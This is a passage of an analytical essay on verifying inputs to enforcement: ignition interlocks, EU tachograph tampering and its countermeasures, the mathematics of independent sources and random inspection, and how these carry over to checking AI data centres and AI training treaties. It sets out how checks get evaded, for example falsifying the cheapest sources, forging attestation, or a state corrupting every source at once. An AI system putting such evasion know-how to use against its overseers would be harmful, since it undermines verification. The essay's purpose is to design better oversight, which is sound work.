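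When Iowa adopted the camera requirement, Associated Press (2018) explained that a car would still start on another person's breath, but the interlock company would then notify the state, and the driver could lose the restricted licence and face criminal charges. Letting the car start avoids stranding a driver because of a blurred picture, but enforcement then depends on somebody acting on the photographs. In Barrett and colleagues' survey, 12 states said they often imposed sanctions for breaking the programme's rules, four said occasionally, five rarely and three never. In five states the interlock companies owned the data, and the officials running the programme couldn't access or use it.

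### Lorries that seemed to stand still

European law limits how long lorry and coach drivers may work without rest, and a tachograph in the cab records their hours. In the digital version, compulsory in new vehicles since 2006, a motion sensor at the gearbox sends encrypted signals to a recording unit, and each driver inserts a personal card. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011) reports that enforcement bodies widely agreed the digital tachograph was a "tamper-proof way of recording driving data" and a great improvement on the old paper discs.

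The same document also describes how people got around it. Police and inspection bodies estimated that about 30% of tachograph offences involved interference with the motion sensor, so that a working recording unit stored false information about the vehicle's movement. About 40% involved misuse of driver cards, such as driving on another person's card. Workshops' seals on the equipment had no common European standard, and in some countries they were easy to forge. Inspectors also had doubts about the workshops. Researchers estimated that around 30% of those servicing the older tachographs had been involved in fraud, and the authorities tried to exclude those workshops when accrediting workshops for digital tachographs.

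This suggests that cheating moved from the recorder to everything around it. But the European Commission had no historical figures on fraud, so we don't know whether the total rose or fell when the digital recorder arrived. In 2007 and 2008, officers made about nine million roadside checks and found around 300,000 offences involving recording equipment, or roughly 3%. British officers reported 10–20%. Inspectors tend to stop lorries that look suspicious, so neither figure gives the rate for all lorries. The tachograph evidence supports the weak claim that some cheating moves to the inputs, but it can't settle the strong one.

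Lawmakers responded by adding a second input. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1266/2009* (2009) required new tachographs, from October 2012, to compare the motion sensor with at least one independent source of movement data. If the sensor shows the lorry standing still while the other source shows it moving for more than a minute, the unit records a "Vehicle Motion Conflict" but does not stop the engine or issue a fine. An inspector who finds the record can look for the reason, which might be a fault. Lorries could keep their existing tachographs, so the check spread only as companies bought new vehicles or equipment.

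The European Commission expected the new specifications to make manipulation "more complicated, but not impossible". Later rules made satellite positioning the second source. Satellite signals can also be false, so the European Union added a way for receivers to check that a signal comes from its Galileo satellites. *From Testing to Operations*, from the EU's space agency, dates the start of that service to 24 July 2025. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* says that since December 2025 every newly registered lorry and bus has needed a tachograph that can use it.

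The rules also had to cover more vehicles. A company that moved goods in small vans had no need to falsify a tachograph, because the vans weren't required to have one. According to the European Commission's *Tachograph*, vans of 2.5 to 3.5 tonnes have needed one since 1 July 2026 if they carry goods across borders for payment.

Officers still check lorries by the road. European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)405* (2024) counted 3.6 million vehicles, down from 4.1 million in 2019–2020.

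### Independence is worth more than number

The second motion source helps because whatever deceives the first one will probably not deceive it too. Suppose three sources answer a yes-or-no question, each is false with probability p = 0.05, and the enforcer goes by the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is false with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.00725,

or about 0.7%. If all three copy one feed, they are all false together, and the majority is false 5% of the time. A hundred copies would do no better. The median of several price reports has the same weakness when every reporter reads one exchange.

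Most real sources fall somewhere in between. Say they all rely on one shared feed in a fraction λ of cases and are independent otherwise. The majority is then false with probability

λ × 0.05 + (1 − λ) × 0.00725.

With λ = 0.2 this is 1.6%, more than double the independent figure. Adding more sources of the same kind cannot bring it below λ × 0.05, or 1%. A regulator with three partly dependent sources may therefore gain more by finding out what they share than by adding a fourth.

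The discussion so far assumes that errors are accidental, but cheats choose which sources to corrupt. Hu and Ruan describe the most realistic attackers as adaptive, watching conditions and then taking the cheapest path. Suppose a regulator checks how much computing a company's data centre has done by using the company's own log, an electricity meter and a visiting inspector. Falsifying the log would cost $10,000, the meter $50,000 and the inspector's report $5 million. Under majority rule, the company needs to falsify only the two cheapest, for $60,000. A better meter would raise that price, but making the inspector harder to bribe would not.

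The regulator could insist that all three agree, which raises the price of cheating to $5.06 million. But if each source wrongly accuses an honest company in 5% of checks, at least one will do so in about 14%. With only two sources, the regulator can't take a majority, though it can still detect a conflict, as the tachograph does. Two independent sources with 5% error rates are both wrong only 0.25% of the time, but they disagree 9.5% of the time, and someone has to investigate each disagreement.

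Combining sources doesn't remove the need for honest ones. In *Addressing Trust Challenges in Blockchain Oracles using Asymmetric Byzantine Quorums*, Rahman, Titouna and Naït-Abdesselam (2024) propose a system for a farm whose smart contract waters the fields according to sensor readings. The system discards readings too far from the median and averages the rest. They assume that most sensors work correctly, and acknowledge that a malicious majority would put the system in jeopardy. If the water company pays the farmer based on the readings and the farmer owns every sensor, adding more sensors does little to prevent cheating.

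### Inspections that nobody can predict

Inspectors can't check everything, but a cheat who doesn't know what they will check has to treat every record as a risk. Let q be the chance that an inspector checks a particular day's record, F the fine and g the gain from falsifying that record. Assume that a check always exposes the fraud and that the cheat then loses the gain as well. Cheating doesn't pay if

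g < q × F / (1 − q).

European law required countries to check at least 3% of drivers' working days. The European Commission found that fines for the most serious offences ran from €58.23 in Malta to €5,000 or more in Austria, Cyprus, Germany and Ireland. At q = 0.03, a €5,000 fine deters anyone who would gain less than about €155 from a false record. The Maltese fine deters anyone who would gain less than €1.80. (The real deterrent was often stronger, since one check could expose weeks of false records, and some countries could impound the lorry or imprison the offender.)

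Increasing q to 30% would raise the first figure to about €2,140 but the second to only €25. The effects of inspection and punishment multiply, so a country that neglects one gets little from the other.

Inspectors also have to look at the right moment. Ordinary audits rarely caught dishonest tachograph workshops, because a workshop could do honest work for the auditor. The Netherlands instead tried sending the nearest inspector to a workshop just after a randomly chosen calibration and having the workshop repeat the job for comparison. The engineers in the Gujarat pollution experiment repeated auditors' measurements for a similar reason.

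Officers' skill may matter more than their number. One study found that 258 British officers carried out most of the country's roadside and company checks, while Germany used 5,937 officers. It credited the British officers' training and equipment. Initial training on the digital tachograph ranged from 5 hours in Estonia to 100 in Slovakia.

### Time to find out

A check helps only if its result arrives in time. Hu and Ruan judge defences by whether detection and response come before a loss is irreversible. If detecting a false input takes a time T₁ and responding to it takes T₂, the enforcer should wait at least

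T₁ + T₂

before doing anything that nobody can undo. The false advance on the map of Myrnohrad was gone by the next morning, so a wait of one day would have been enough. Exposing a false safety test might take months.

A delay before inspection can also help the cheat. At night, police in France stopped lorries that showed clear signs of tachograph fraud, but no workshop could examine them until morning. If the officers didn't immobilize a lorry, its driver had the night to remove the evidence. It was sensible to hold the lorry at once and decide on the punishment later. An AI gate could likewise keep a suspect model locked in while people investigate.

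The enforcer's response in the meantime should depend on how good the evidence is. Suppose 10 of 1,000 data centres are cheating, and a remote check flags 95% of the cheats and 5% of the honest ones. It will flag about 59 centres, of which about 50 are honest. Shutting down all 59 would punish about five honest operators for every cheat. If a second, independent check with the same error rates covers those 59, it will flag 11 or 12, of which 9 are cheats. That is enough to justify a temporary suspension, though perhaps not enough to take away a licence without a hearing. If the second check uses the same data as the first, it will mostly flag the same honest operators again, and the regulator will wrongly feel more confident.

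Interlock programmes have steps of this sort. Twenty-three of the states that responded to Barrett and colleagues extend a driver's time on the device by 30 days to a year after a violation, and some add satellite tracking for drivers who keep breaking the rules.

A smaller automatic penalty also reduces what a company gains by corrupting a report. To deter corruption, a regulator must ensure that the company would lose more than it gains, either by increasing the loss or by reducing the gain. If one bad test result means a week's extra inspection instead of a closed data centre, the company has much less reason to pressure the tester. The large penalty that deters cheating can come later, from people who have examined more than one report.

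A company with enough at stake will accept a small penalty, such as a week's inspection, while its forbidden training run finishes. Small penalties are therefore safe only if the enforcer has already blocked whatever can't be reversed.

### Extra operators and secrets

A false result is easier to catch when several operators repeat the calculation, but a leak is also more likely if each operator holds the same secret, such as a company's model.

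*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* adds that spreading the operators across several countries doesn't solve this if each operator sees everything, because one compromised country is then enough. It proposes multi-party computation, in which operators calculate jointly on pieces of the data and none holds the whole. If each of five operators independently has a 5% chance of being corrupt, requiring three of the five pieces to read the secret would cut the chance of a leak from 23% to about 0.1%. Multi-party computation is slower and needs much more network traffic, which would be a serious burden with a large AI model.

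A regulator can avoid some of the trade-off by considering what information each checker needs. Twenty organizations can safely compare a data centre's electricity bills with the computing it declares, since the bills reveal little about the model. Very few should rerun part of the training, because that requires access to the model itself.

### Who checks the check?

One objection to all of these remedies is that every check on an input is another input. However many checks a designer adds, nothing else checks the last one. An interlock gets a camera because someone other than the driver might blow into it, but then somebody has to look at the photographs, and the state has to trust the company that stores them. A tachograph gets a satellite receiver because its motion sensor might be wrong. The satellite signal might also be false, so the receiver checks its signature, using certified public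 keys from a European service centre. If the service centre published the wrong keys, the whole chain would accept the wrong signals.

This seems logically right, and it shows that nobody can build an enforcer that depends on no one. It would be a decisive objection if checks were meant to provide certainty.

The usual reply is that the purpose is to make cheating cost more than it gains. Dionna Glaze, who worked on protected computing at Google until 2025, put it this way in a remark that *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* quotes: "No security layer has ever been bulletproof." Glaze saw the technology's purpose as making it too expensive to force a cloud company to hand over its customers' data. On this view a check can be quite fallible and still be worth having. If a cheat must get past n independent checks at costs c₁ to cₙ, cheating doesn't pay when

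c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ > g.

Adding independent checks also raises the chance of detection. Three checks that each miss half of all cheats together miss only one in eight. A designer can stop adding checks when the next one would be a greater burden than the cheating it would prevent, even though that leaves the last check unchecked. Enforcement can work despite such gaps. With ignition interlocks, re-arrests fell by about two thirds even though drivers could borrow a car or have someone else give the breath sample.

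However, the reply depends on conditions that AI oversight may not meet. One is that the gain g from cheating is limited. A haulage company that overworks its drivers saves some wages, and a fine can exceed those savings. But a government that expects a decisive military advantage from a forbidden model may think the advantage outweighs any penalty the other parties could impose.

A check also has to stay expensive to defeat throughout the equipment's life, but the price may fall well before the equipment is retired. Researchers cut the price of forging a server's attestation from about $170,000 to under $1,000. The decline can also be slower. In 2011, the European Commission warned that tachograph law had no way to keep up with progress in code-breaking, so the encryption it prescribed was becoming obsolete.

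Most importantly, extra sources make cheating harder only if the cheat has to corrupt each one separately. A state that secretly breaks a treaty limiting AI training may own the data centre, the power company and the telephone network, employ the inspectors and appoint the judges. It can then corrupt all five with a single order, without bribing each one. In the earlier formula λ is then 1, and the five reports are worth no more than one. The same applies to protected processors if one government has legal power over all the machines and every communication path between them, as *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* warns when discussing secret demands from the US government.

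The usual threat of exposure also doesn't work well against such a state. A cloud company might refuse to spy on its customers because one whistleblower could ruin its business, but a government can jail the whistleblower.

The other parties to the treaty would need at least one source of information that the state can't control, such as satellite pictures, foreign chip makers' sales records, their own intelligence services, or independent inspectors who may go where they like. A state with something to hide has good reason to refuse such inspectors, and Iraq accepted them only after losing a war.
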